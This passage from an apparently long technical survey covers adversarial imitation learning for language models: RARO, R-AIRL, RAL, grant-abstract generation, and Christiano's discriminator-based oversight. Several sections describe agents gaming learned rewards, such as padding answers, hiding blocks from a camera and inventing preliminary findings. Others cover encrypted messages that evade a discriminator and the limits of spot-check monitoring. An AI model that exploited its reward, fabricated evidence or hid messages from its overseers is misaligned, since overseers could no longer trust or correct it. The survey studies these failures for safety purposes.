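| Task and model size | Cloning | RARO | Verifier as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
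| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO scored within about 3 points of training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. It fell 7 to 10 points short on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. This suggests that the critic can replace a verifier only to the extent that it can check the answers itself.

The third task was writing poems, which has no verifier. GPT-5 preferred the RARO model's poem to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the model trained by cloning. The rewards swung up and down during RARO training, though the poems improved overall.

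RARO depends heavily on replaying old answers and on the critic's written reasoning. When Cai and colleagues trained the smallest DeepMath model without the replay, the policy cycled through a few tricks that fooled the critic, and accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Without the critic's written reasoning, accuracy fell to 35.9%. Both results are about the same as cloning's.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use more supervision. Their method, R-AIRL, needs the expert's written reasoning as well as the answer. The discriminator estimates, token by token, whether a trace belongs to a positive or a negative set:

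- The positive set contains the expert's traces and any policy trace that reaches the same final answer as the expert.
- The negative set contains policy traces that reach a different answer and expert traces into which a program has inserted errors.

Both sets contain writing by the policy and by the expert, so the discriminator can't tell the sets apart by style alone. For a problem with one correct answer, comparing the policy's answer with the expert's is a verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as verifier-free. This comparison wouldn't work for poems, because two good poems on the same subject almost never match.

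When only the last token was rewarded, R-AIRL beat cloning by about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for all three models tested. On a medical and a general science benchmark, it ranged from 3.9 points worse than cloning to 1.7 points better. Rewarding every token was less stable, and one model's GSM8K accuracy fell to 38.4%, compared with 85.8% for the last-token reward. The algorithm averages the scores over the whole trace before it updates the policy, so the extra scores add more of the discriminator's errors to the update without identifying which step was wrong.

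The learned reward was also useful after training. When it was used to pick one of 16 solutions written by each model, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 settings. To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into a correct solution and looked for the largest drop in reward between consecutive tokens. For the best model, this drop fell within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. The discriminator had also trained on artificially corrupted solutions, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

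### A reward with eight named features

When a discriminator receives the whole answer, it's hard to tell which features it uses. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reduce each answer to eight numbers: its length, the proportions of five topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and the product of each pair, which gives 44 weights and a constant. The reward is log D. Somebody has to choose the features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, but a programmer can then read the weights.

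The demonstrations came from language models, despite the title. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers to suit either adults or children, and each audience had its own discriminator. The table shows how often the trained Qwen2.5-3B beat its original version, excluding ties, as graded by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 79.0% |
| Learned reward alone | 72.1% |
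| Cloning, then the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8% |
| Cloning, then the learned reward | 85.8% |

The learned reward therefore added something to cloning that the two scores alone did not. But with a different student, Gemma 3 4B, training on the two scores after cloning won 75.9% of the time, while training on the learned reward won only 61.8%. The scores come from another language model, Gemma 3 27B, so part of the supervision comes from a frozen judge and not from the demonstrations.

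The readable weights helped explain one failure. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator after the first fit, the student's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens on average, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The weights on length were positive for both audiences, so longer answers tended to earn more reward. Refitting the discriminator during training kept the average near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving win rates of 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting.

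### A judge as the only reward

Bou and colleagues use a whole language model as the judge in their method, *reinforced adversarial learning* (RAL). A judge trained alongside the generator steered it towards biomedical abstracts, but a frozen judge did not. RAL needs prompts and reference answers, but not reasoning traces.

The generator writes its reasoning and then an answer. The judge receives the prompt and the answer but never the reasoning. Without any reasoning of its own, it outputs a single letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and D is the probability it gives to A. The generator's reward is

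r = valid · D,

where "valid" is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. Malformed outputs also stay out of the judge's training data, because they could leak reasoning into its input.

Bou and colleagues chose D as the reward because it worked stably, but there is also a theoretical reason, which Damani and colleagues gave for VARL. Let p and q be the probabilities of an answer under the references and under the generator. For an ideal judge, D = p/(p + q), and the generator's average reward is

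Σ pq/(p + q) = ½ − ¼ · Σ (p − q)²/(p + q).

The sum on the right is the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, another f-divergence. It is zero only when the generator matches the references, and the average reward is then at its maximum of ½.

If a question has exactly one correct answer and the generator produces it with probability a, an ideal judge assigns the correct answer a score of D = 1/(1 + a) and every wrong answer 0, so it ranks answers as a verifier would. Whether RAL can replace a verifier on such questions depends on how closely a trained judge approaches this ideal.

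Several additions keep training stable. Like VARL, RAL has an accuracy gate, which compares a running average over batches with a threshold of 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After a fixed number of skipped updates, usually 50, the judge trains anyway. For the hardest task, Bou and colleagues also replayed past outputs and their references, which made up a third of each judge batch. In that task, a second copy of the judge calculated the rewards. After each update, the copy's weights moved 0.5% of the way towards the judge's current weights, so after a sudden change in the judge, they took about 138 updates to move halfway to the new values.

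### Tests with the verifier hidden

Bou and colleagues tested whether the judge had learned what makes an answer correct by trying RAL on three tasks that do have a verifier and using the verifier only for scoring. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, Countdown-Code, and deriving a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation that usually leaves out hydrogen atoms. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES, and its formula is C2H6O.

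| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| Verifier as reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |

The multiplication generator had 0.6 billion parameters, and its largest judge had 4 billion. The largest judge in the other two tasks had 32 billion. The figures are accuracies, except in Countdown-Code, where a readable but wrong solution earns 0.2, so a score of 0.878 means the model solved between 85% and 88% of the problems.

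A judge trained only to recognise reference answers did about as well as a verifier. It probably didn't have to calculate the products, because a model can rule out many wrong answers to 1,234 × 5,678 by noticing that the product must end in 2 and be close to 7 million. The judge's scores did tend to be lower for answers further from the correct product, and this tendency was stronger for larger judges.

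However, the comparison doesn't show that RAL is better than a verifier. On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals are about as wide as sampling 800 test problems would make them, so they don't include the variation between training runs. For every method, Bou and colleagues reported the best score reached on the held-out problems during training, which makes all the scores optimistic. It also favors RAL, which trained for longer than the methods with a verifier and so had more chances at a high score. Bou and colleagues all work for Edison Scientific, where they developed RAL, though they have released the code and data for others to check.

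On molecular formulas, RAL beats training with the verifier by more than the margins of error. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because the judge can score some wrong answers above others, so the generator still learns from groups in which no answer is correct. But cloning the reference answers was far more accurate than either method, so it would have been the better choice here.

The cloned model scored 0.5% on multiplication, but it had to write the product immediately, while the other models could work it out first. The result shows that reasoning helps with long multiplication, but not how RAL compares with cloning worked solutions.

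The judge also got help from its prompts. The multiplication prompt described the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt stated the rules and whether the model had changed the test file. The Countdown-Code references were GPT-5.5's solutions, and Bou and colleagues kept only those that passed a program's checks. The method therefore worked without a verifier during training, but they had used one to select these references.

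### Does a larger judge help?

Larger judges clearly helped in Bou and colleagues' experiments. On Countdown-Code, the generators trained with small judges stopped improving or got worse, while the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge kept improving and passed the verifier-trained model by step 4,000. Ye and colleagues found no such benefit in GAD. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.8 on the chat prompts when trained with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, compared with 48.9 when the discriminator was its own size. Doubling the discriminator's size for a 7-billion-parameter student also slightly lowered the score.

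The tasks may explain the difference. A number or a formula leaves little room for style, so a more capable judge still has to distinguish answers by whether they are right. A chat answer has many small features that distinguish GPT-5-Chat from a much smaller student. A larger discriminator can detect more of them, including ones the student can't change, and become too accurate to be useful. RAL's gate protects against this, while Ye and colleagues relied on the initial preparation to keep the networks balanced. The discriminators they tried were also only about twice the student's size, whereas the largest Countdown-Code judge was 19 times the size of its generator. Varying the judge's size on both kinds of task, with the same gate, could separate these explanations.

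### Grant abstracts written from a title

In Bou and colleagues' hardest task, the generator, Qwen3-32B, had to write the abstract of a grant proposal from its title. The references were about 20,000 abstracts of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the 2026 fiscal year. The judge was Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters as the generator.

In the test, evaluators saw a title with its real abstract and a generated one, and chose which they thought was generated. The evaluators were people with a doctorate in a biomedical field or studying for one, and five recent language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The fooling rate is the share of wrong choices, so random guessing gives 50%.

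| Writer | People fooled | Language models fooled, average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% | 4% or less |
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

Training most clearly improved the generator's ability to fool the language models, which almost always recognised the untrained generator's abstracts. A generator trained by cloning the same references fooled them only 4% of the time. The improvement with people is less certain, because the 55% has a margin of error of 9 points, and its interval overlaps the untrained model's if that model's margin is similar.

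The fooling rate measures how closely an abstract resembles the NIH's, not how good the science is. Even before training, Qwen3-32B fooled people more often than three newer models from leading companies, but this is little evidence that it planned better research. Those models also weren't trained on the 20,000 reference abstracts, so the comparison is a poor measure of how well they could write with the same examples.

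The generator received only a title, so it had no results to report. Real applicants usually describe preliminary findings, and an abstract that does the same looks more like the references. After training, the generator described such findings too. For a proposal on treating acute kidney injury with antioxidant nanoparticles, it wrote that "our preliminary studies demonstrated" a greater benefit in mice than the drug bardoxolone methyl. The real project was about different particles, made from tellurium and caffeic acid. The generator invented the claim or, at best, repeated it from somebody else's study. The abstract fooled all five language models and most of the people who judged it.

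Longer training can't correct this, because the title and abstract don't show whether the findings are real, just as the robot's camera couldn't show whether the gripper still held the object. The reward may even encourage made-up findings, since an abstract that admitted to having no preliminary results would be unusual among the references and would receive a lower reward. In a real application, claiming such findings would be fabricating evidence.

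Bou and colleagues propose giving the generator real research results to write from and showing the judge the same results. If each reference abstract came with the results behind it, the judge could learn that real abstracts agree with their results, and the generator would lose reward for contradicting them. This would require data that the public grant records don't contain. The judge would also need to determine whether a claim follows from a set of experimental results, which is much harder than recognising the style of a grant abstract.

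## What if the agent is more capable than its discriminator?

The proofs that adversarial training copies the demonstrator assume a perfect discriminator. Real discriminators are limited in size and in the information they receive, like the judge of grant abstracts that couldn't distinguish invented findings from real ones. An agent only has to remove the differences its discriminator can detect, because the others don't affect the reward.

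### What a limited discriminator can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a generator can lack most of the variety in the data and still satisfy a discriminator of limited size. Let F be the set of functions that a discriminator with p parameters can represent. The *neural net distance* between two distributions μ and ν is the largest gap in average output that any of these functions finds:

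d(μ, ν) = max over D in F of |E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)]|.

If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the distance is 0.1, no discriminator in F can classify samples from an even mixture of the two distributions with more than 55% accuracy.

Now take m random samples from the real distribution μ, and build a generator that stores them and outputs one at random. Write μ̂ for its distribution. The theorem says that d(μ, μ̂) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), whenever

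m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε².

Here c is a fixed constant, and L limits how fast the discriminator's output can change with its parameters. Other losses add a factor for their range and slope. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the generator needs about p/ε² stored samples, which is about a million for a discriminator with 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1. Such a generator never produces anything new, but the discriminator's accuracy can't exceed 55%.

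The proof starts with a single discriminator, whose average output over 1,000 random samples has less than a one in 100 million chance of differing from its true average by more than 0.1. A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but nearly identical settings give nearly identical outputs, so checking a finite grid of them is enough. The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters, p, while the probability of a large error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, m. A number of samples roughly proportional to p therefore makes the averages accurate for every discriminator at once. Giving the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because its size limits it.

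Arora and colleagues also proved that a mixture of roughly p/ε² simple generators, again ignoring logarithms, can prevent a discriminator from doing much better than outputting 0.5 everywhere. So an output of 0.5 everywhere doesn't prove that the generator matches the data. They report that a follow-up study found generators that lacked the data's variety in practice.

The theorem shows that a generator with little variety could pass, but it doesn't show that training will find one. For a large judge with p = 32 billion parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 3.2 trillion samples, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the judge to overlook a collapse onto a single topic.

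As in the theory of moment matching, if F contains the true reward, a policy at a small distance from the demonstrator earns nearly as much reward as the demonstrator does. That guarantee no longer holds if the true reward depends on something that no function in F can compute. The logistic regression of Wiliński and colleagues is an extreme case, because it gives the same reward to any two answers with the same eight feature values, however else they differ.

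Rare failures also have little effect on an average score. Suppose a discriminator scores whole laps, and the agent crashes on one lap in 1,000 while the demonstrator never crashes. These crashes can change the average score by at most 0.001. To rule them out, ε must be below 0.001, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies p/ε² by 10,000.

The same bound also implies that, with at least m demonstrations and as many samples from the agent, a small distance on the training samples means a small distance on unseen ones. A larger discriminator can detect more differences but needs more demonstrations before this guarantee applies.

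### Why imitation looked safer

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that writing a complete objective for a general-purpose system by hand seems impossibly difficult. A system that maximises a flawed objective may exploit the flaws, and a more capable system is better at finding them. They suggest that the system instead aim to do what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. As it gets better at this, it should become more like that person. If this works as intended, they say, the result should be no worse than if the person had the system's capabilities.

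In the 2015 Arbital essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes imitation as a game with three players. Hugh is a person performing a task, Arthur is the agent, and Eva is the discriminator. Arthur tries to pass as Hugh. Unlike in GAIL, Hugh also tries to pass as Arthur, while still doing the task.

The human has to adapt because the agent may be able to do the task, but not in the same way. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star that the agent can't learn to collect. The discriminator may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The agent then chases stars and scores badly, although it could have scored as well as the human by other means. If the human can understand the discriminator's rule, they can stop collecting stars and demonstrate a way of playing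 that the agent can copy.

Christiano's argument for safety is that Arthur optimises only for Eva's verdict, never for results in the world. Hugh does all the planning for the task. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur will lose by taking it. The system can also block any action that Eva thinks is Arthur's.

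This argument works best when Arthur produces a single answer and Eva examines all of it. In control tasks, the discriminator's input depends on what the agent has done to its surroundings. An agent optimising for the discriminator's verdict can therefore still be optimising for results in the world, because it can raise its reward by changing what the discriminator observes. Robot arms did this to a frozen reward model by hiding blocks from the camera.

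### Why the discriminator's ability matters

The argument also requires Eva to recognise the differences that matter. Taylor and colleagues warn that if the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the agent will learn to write grammatical answers, not correct ones. Requiring the discriminator to be at least as capable as the agent is stricter than necessary for some tasks and not strict enough for others.

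Checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of Sudoku. If humans always solve the puzzles and the agent can't, a discriminator can tell them apart just by checking whether each row, column and box is correct, without being able to solve the puzzle itself.

Checking work can also be harder than producing it. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a system trained to write novels rewords an existing one. A reader with both books would notice, but a reader with only the new one would have to find the original among all the novels ever written. Even a reader far more intelligent than the system might therefore miss the copying.

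A system that produces pictures of cats could hide an encrypted message for a third party in the last binary digit of each pixel's value. These digits would be random in an ordinary picture, and an encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the key. A discriminator without the key therefore can't detect the message, however intelligent it is.

The adversarial reward doesn't encourage hidden messages, so the agent would need some other reason to send them, such as a second reward. For example, if a programmer adds a reward for sales to a reward for writing like an honest salesperson, the agent gains from any dishonesty that raises sales and that the discriminator fails to detect.

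Another possible reason is a goal that the agent acquired during training. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that a good imitator of human decisions is likely to learn some form of planning, because planning produced those decisions. A planner could behave like the human in training but pursue different goals elsewhere. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute this and five other arguments that imitating humans could lead to extinction. However, they discuss supervised learning, so their defence doesn't automatically cover an agent trained by reinforcement learning to fool a discriminator.

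Even a perfect imitation may not be safe. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, one participant worries that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. If so, an accurate imitation would share the fault, and a discriminator would have no basis for penalising it.

### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is a larger discriminator. In experiments, this helped on arithmetic and code but not when small models copied a stronger model's chat answers. Bou and colleagues point out that the extra computation is needed only during training, because users don't need the discriminator afterwards. But a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as the discriminator. Stable training also limits how much more capable the discriminator can be than the agent. Christiano notes that experiments with generative adversarial networks require the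 generator and discriminator to be roughly equal.

A discriminator could also examine the agent's computation. The plan to send a hidden message might be visible there, even if the message isn't visible in the picture. But nobody has a record of the computation in the demonstrator's brain. If the agent's samples were the only ones with internal data, the discriminator could identify them by that alone. This is one reason recent methods usually withhold the generator's reasoning from the judge. R-AIRL's discriminator receives reasoning from both sides, but its experiments measured accuracy and didn't look for concealed differences. Written reasoning may also leave out part of what the model computed.

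Taylor and colleagues discuss a related idea from Christiano, in which the agent produces a report with each action to help an overseer assess the action. If the agent writes a novel, for example, the report could list the works the novel borrows from. Taylor and colleagues don't know what form a report should take if it also has to reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

Christiano proposes that people check only some decisions. The system usually carries out the action chosen by the agent, Arthur, immediately, but it pauses first at random or when another system flags a possible mistake. During a pause, a human, Hugh, studies the situation and chooses his own action without being told Arthur's. Eva, the discriminator, sees both actions and guesses which is whose. Arthur gets 1 if she is wrong and −1 if she is right. Arthur chooses every action as if a check will follow,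 so even rare checks can influence all of Arthur's decisions.

Rare checks are less useful for catching failures that training hasn't removed. If people check 1% of decisions at random, and the agent does something harmful once in 1,000 decisions, they will check a harmful one about once in 100,000 decisions. By then, about 99 other harmful actions will have gone ahead. So people also need a system that picks out suspicious cases for them to check.

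Selective human checks worked in the robot experiments by Singh and colleagues, but the task was easy to judge, since anyone could tell from a picture whether a mug was on a coaster. People with biomedical training did no better than chance at telling real grant abstracts from generated ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that human vision may be like a network of moderate size, in which case generated pictures could look realistic to people without matching the true distribution.

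Two other remedies rely less on the discriminator. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) adds a safety layer that converts every action the policy proposes into one from a safe set. It derives a formula for the probabilities of the resulting actions, so adversarial training can include the layer from the start. The worst-case safety guarantee doesn't depend on the discriminator, but somebody has to define what counts as safe, which is possible for avoiding collisions but not for writing a truthful grant abstract.

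Another option is to score the agent by the probability it gives to the human's actual answer, as behavioural cloning with a logarithmic loss does. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* says that this avoids the problem of hidden messages. An agent that always hides a particular message can produce only the few digit patterns that encode it. Nearly all the human's pictures have other patterns, so the agent gives them a probability of zero and scores very badly. However, these probabilities may take too much computation to calculate, as they do for a model that reasons before it answers.

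### Can the agent surpass the demonstrator?

If adversarial imitation works perfectly, the agent performs exactly as well as the demonstrator. Christiano writes that Abbeel and Ng's method can't outperform the expert and will copy every quirk that its linear features can measure.

He doesn't think this limits imitation to human ability, because the demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. An agent trained in one round could help a person give better demonstrations for the next. He calls it an open question how far this can go. Any fault the discriminator misses in one round could also end up in the next set of demonstrations.

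Inferring a reward can also let an agent outperform its demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator goes left 80% of the time because left earns 1.39 more reward than right, and goes right only by mistake. GAIL copies the mistakes, but an agent that maximises the inferred reward without an entropy bonus always goes left, which gains an average of 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.28 per decision. If the demonstrator instead goes right 20% of the time on purpose, perhaps to be unpredictable to an opponent, the same agent does worse than the demonstrator.

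The inferred reward also has to be right about behaviour the demonstrator never showed. Suppose the kart can jump a barrier and skip half the track, but the jump needs more precise timing than any human player has. The recordings look the same whether the players would consider this brilliant driving or cheating. More than one reward can fit the demonstrations even when the demonstrator could have taken every action, and a more capable agent adds to this ambiguity because it has more options that the demonstrator lacked.

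Co-training can't distinguish real improvements on the demonstrator from exploitation of errors in the learned reward, because it penalises every departure from the demonstrator's behaviour. For the agent to do better than the demonstrator, the programmer has to stop updating the discriminator at some point, and the agent can then exploit any errors left in the frozen reward.

When Wiliński and colleagues froze their discriminator, a randomly chosen expert answer scored higher than a randomly chosen student answer only 7.6% of the time by the end of training. The student had far surpassed the expert on the learned reward, but it had mostly learned to write longer answers. When they kept refitting the discriminator, the figure stayed near 54%, close to the 50% expected if the student matched the expert perfectly. A score above the expert's can reflect either real improvement or exploitation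 of the learned reward, and other evidence is needed to tell which.

One cautious approach is to optimise only a little. Choosing the best of 16 answers from a fixed model makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million exploit remains rare. But the gain may also be small. Wiliński and colleagues' reward was good at distinguishing expert answers from a model's, but when they used it to choose among 16 of the model's own answers, the chosen answer beat a random alternative only 58% of the time, excluding ties. They suggest the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much.

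Another approach is to maximise the reward with a KL penalty for moving away from an imitation of a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty becomes unreliable when the imitation is a Bayesian prediction of what the person would do. If the agent always takes an action to which the imitation gives probability q, the penalty is log(1/q). Suppose the person would never take that action, but the imitation, for lack of evidence, gives it a probability of 1%. The penalty is then only 4.6, whereas it would be infinite if measured against the person's real policy.

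Cohen and colleagues propose using an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain. This gives a formal bound on how far the agent can depart from trusted behaviour. However, the exact method takes too much computation to use, so any practical version would have to approximate it.
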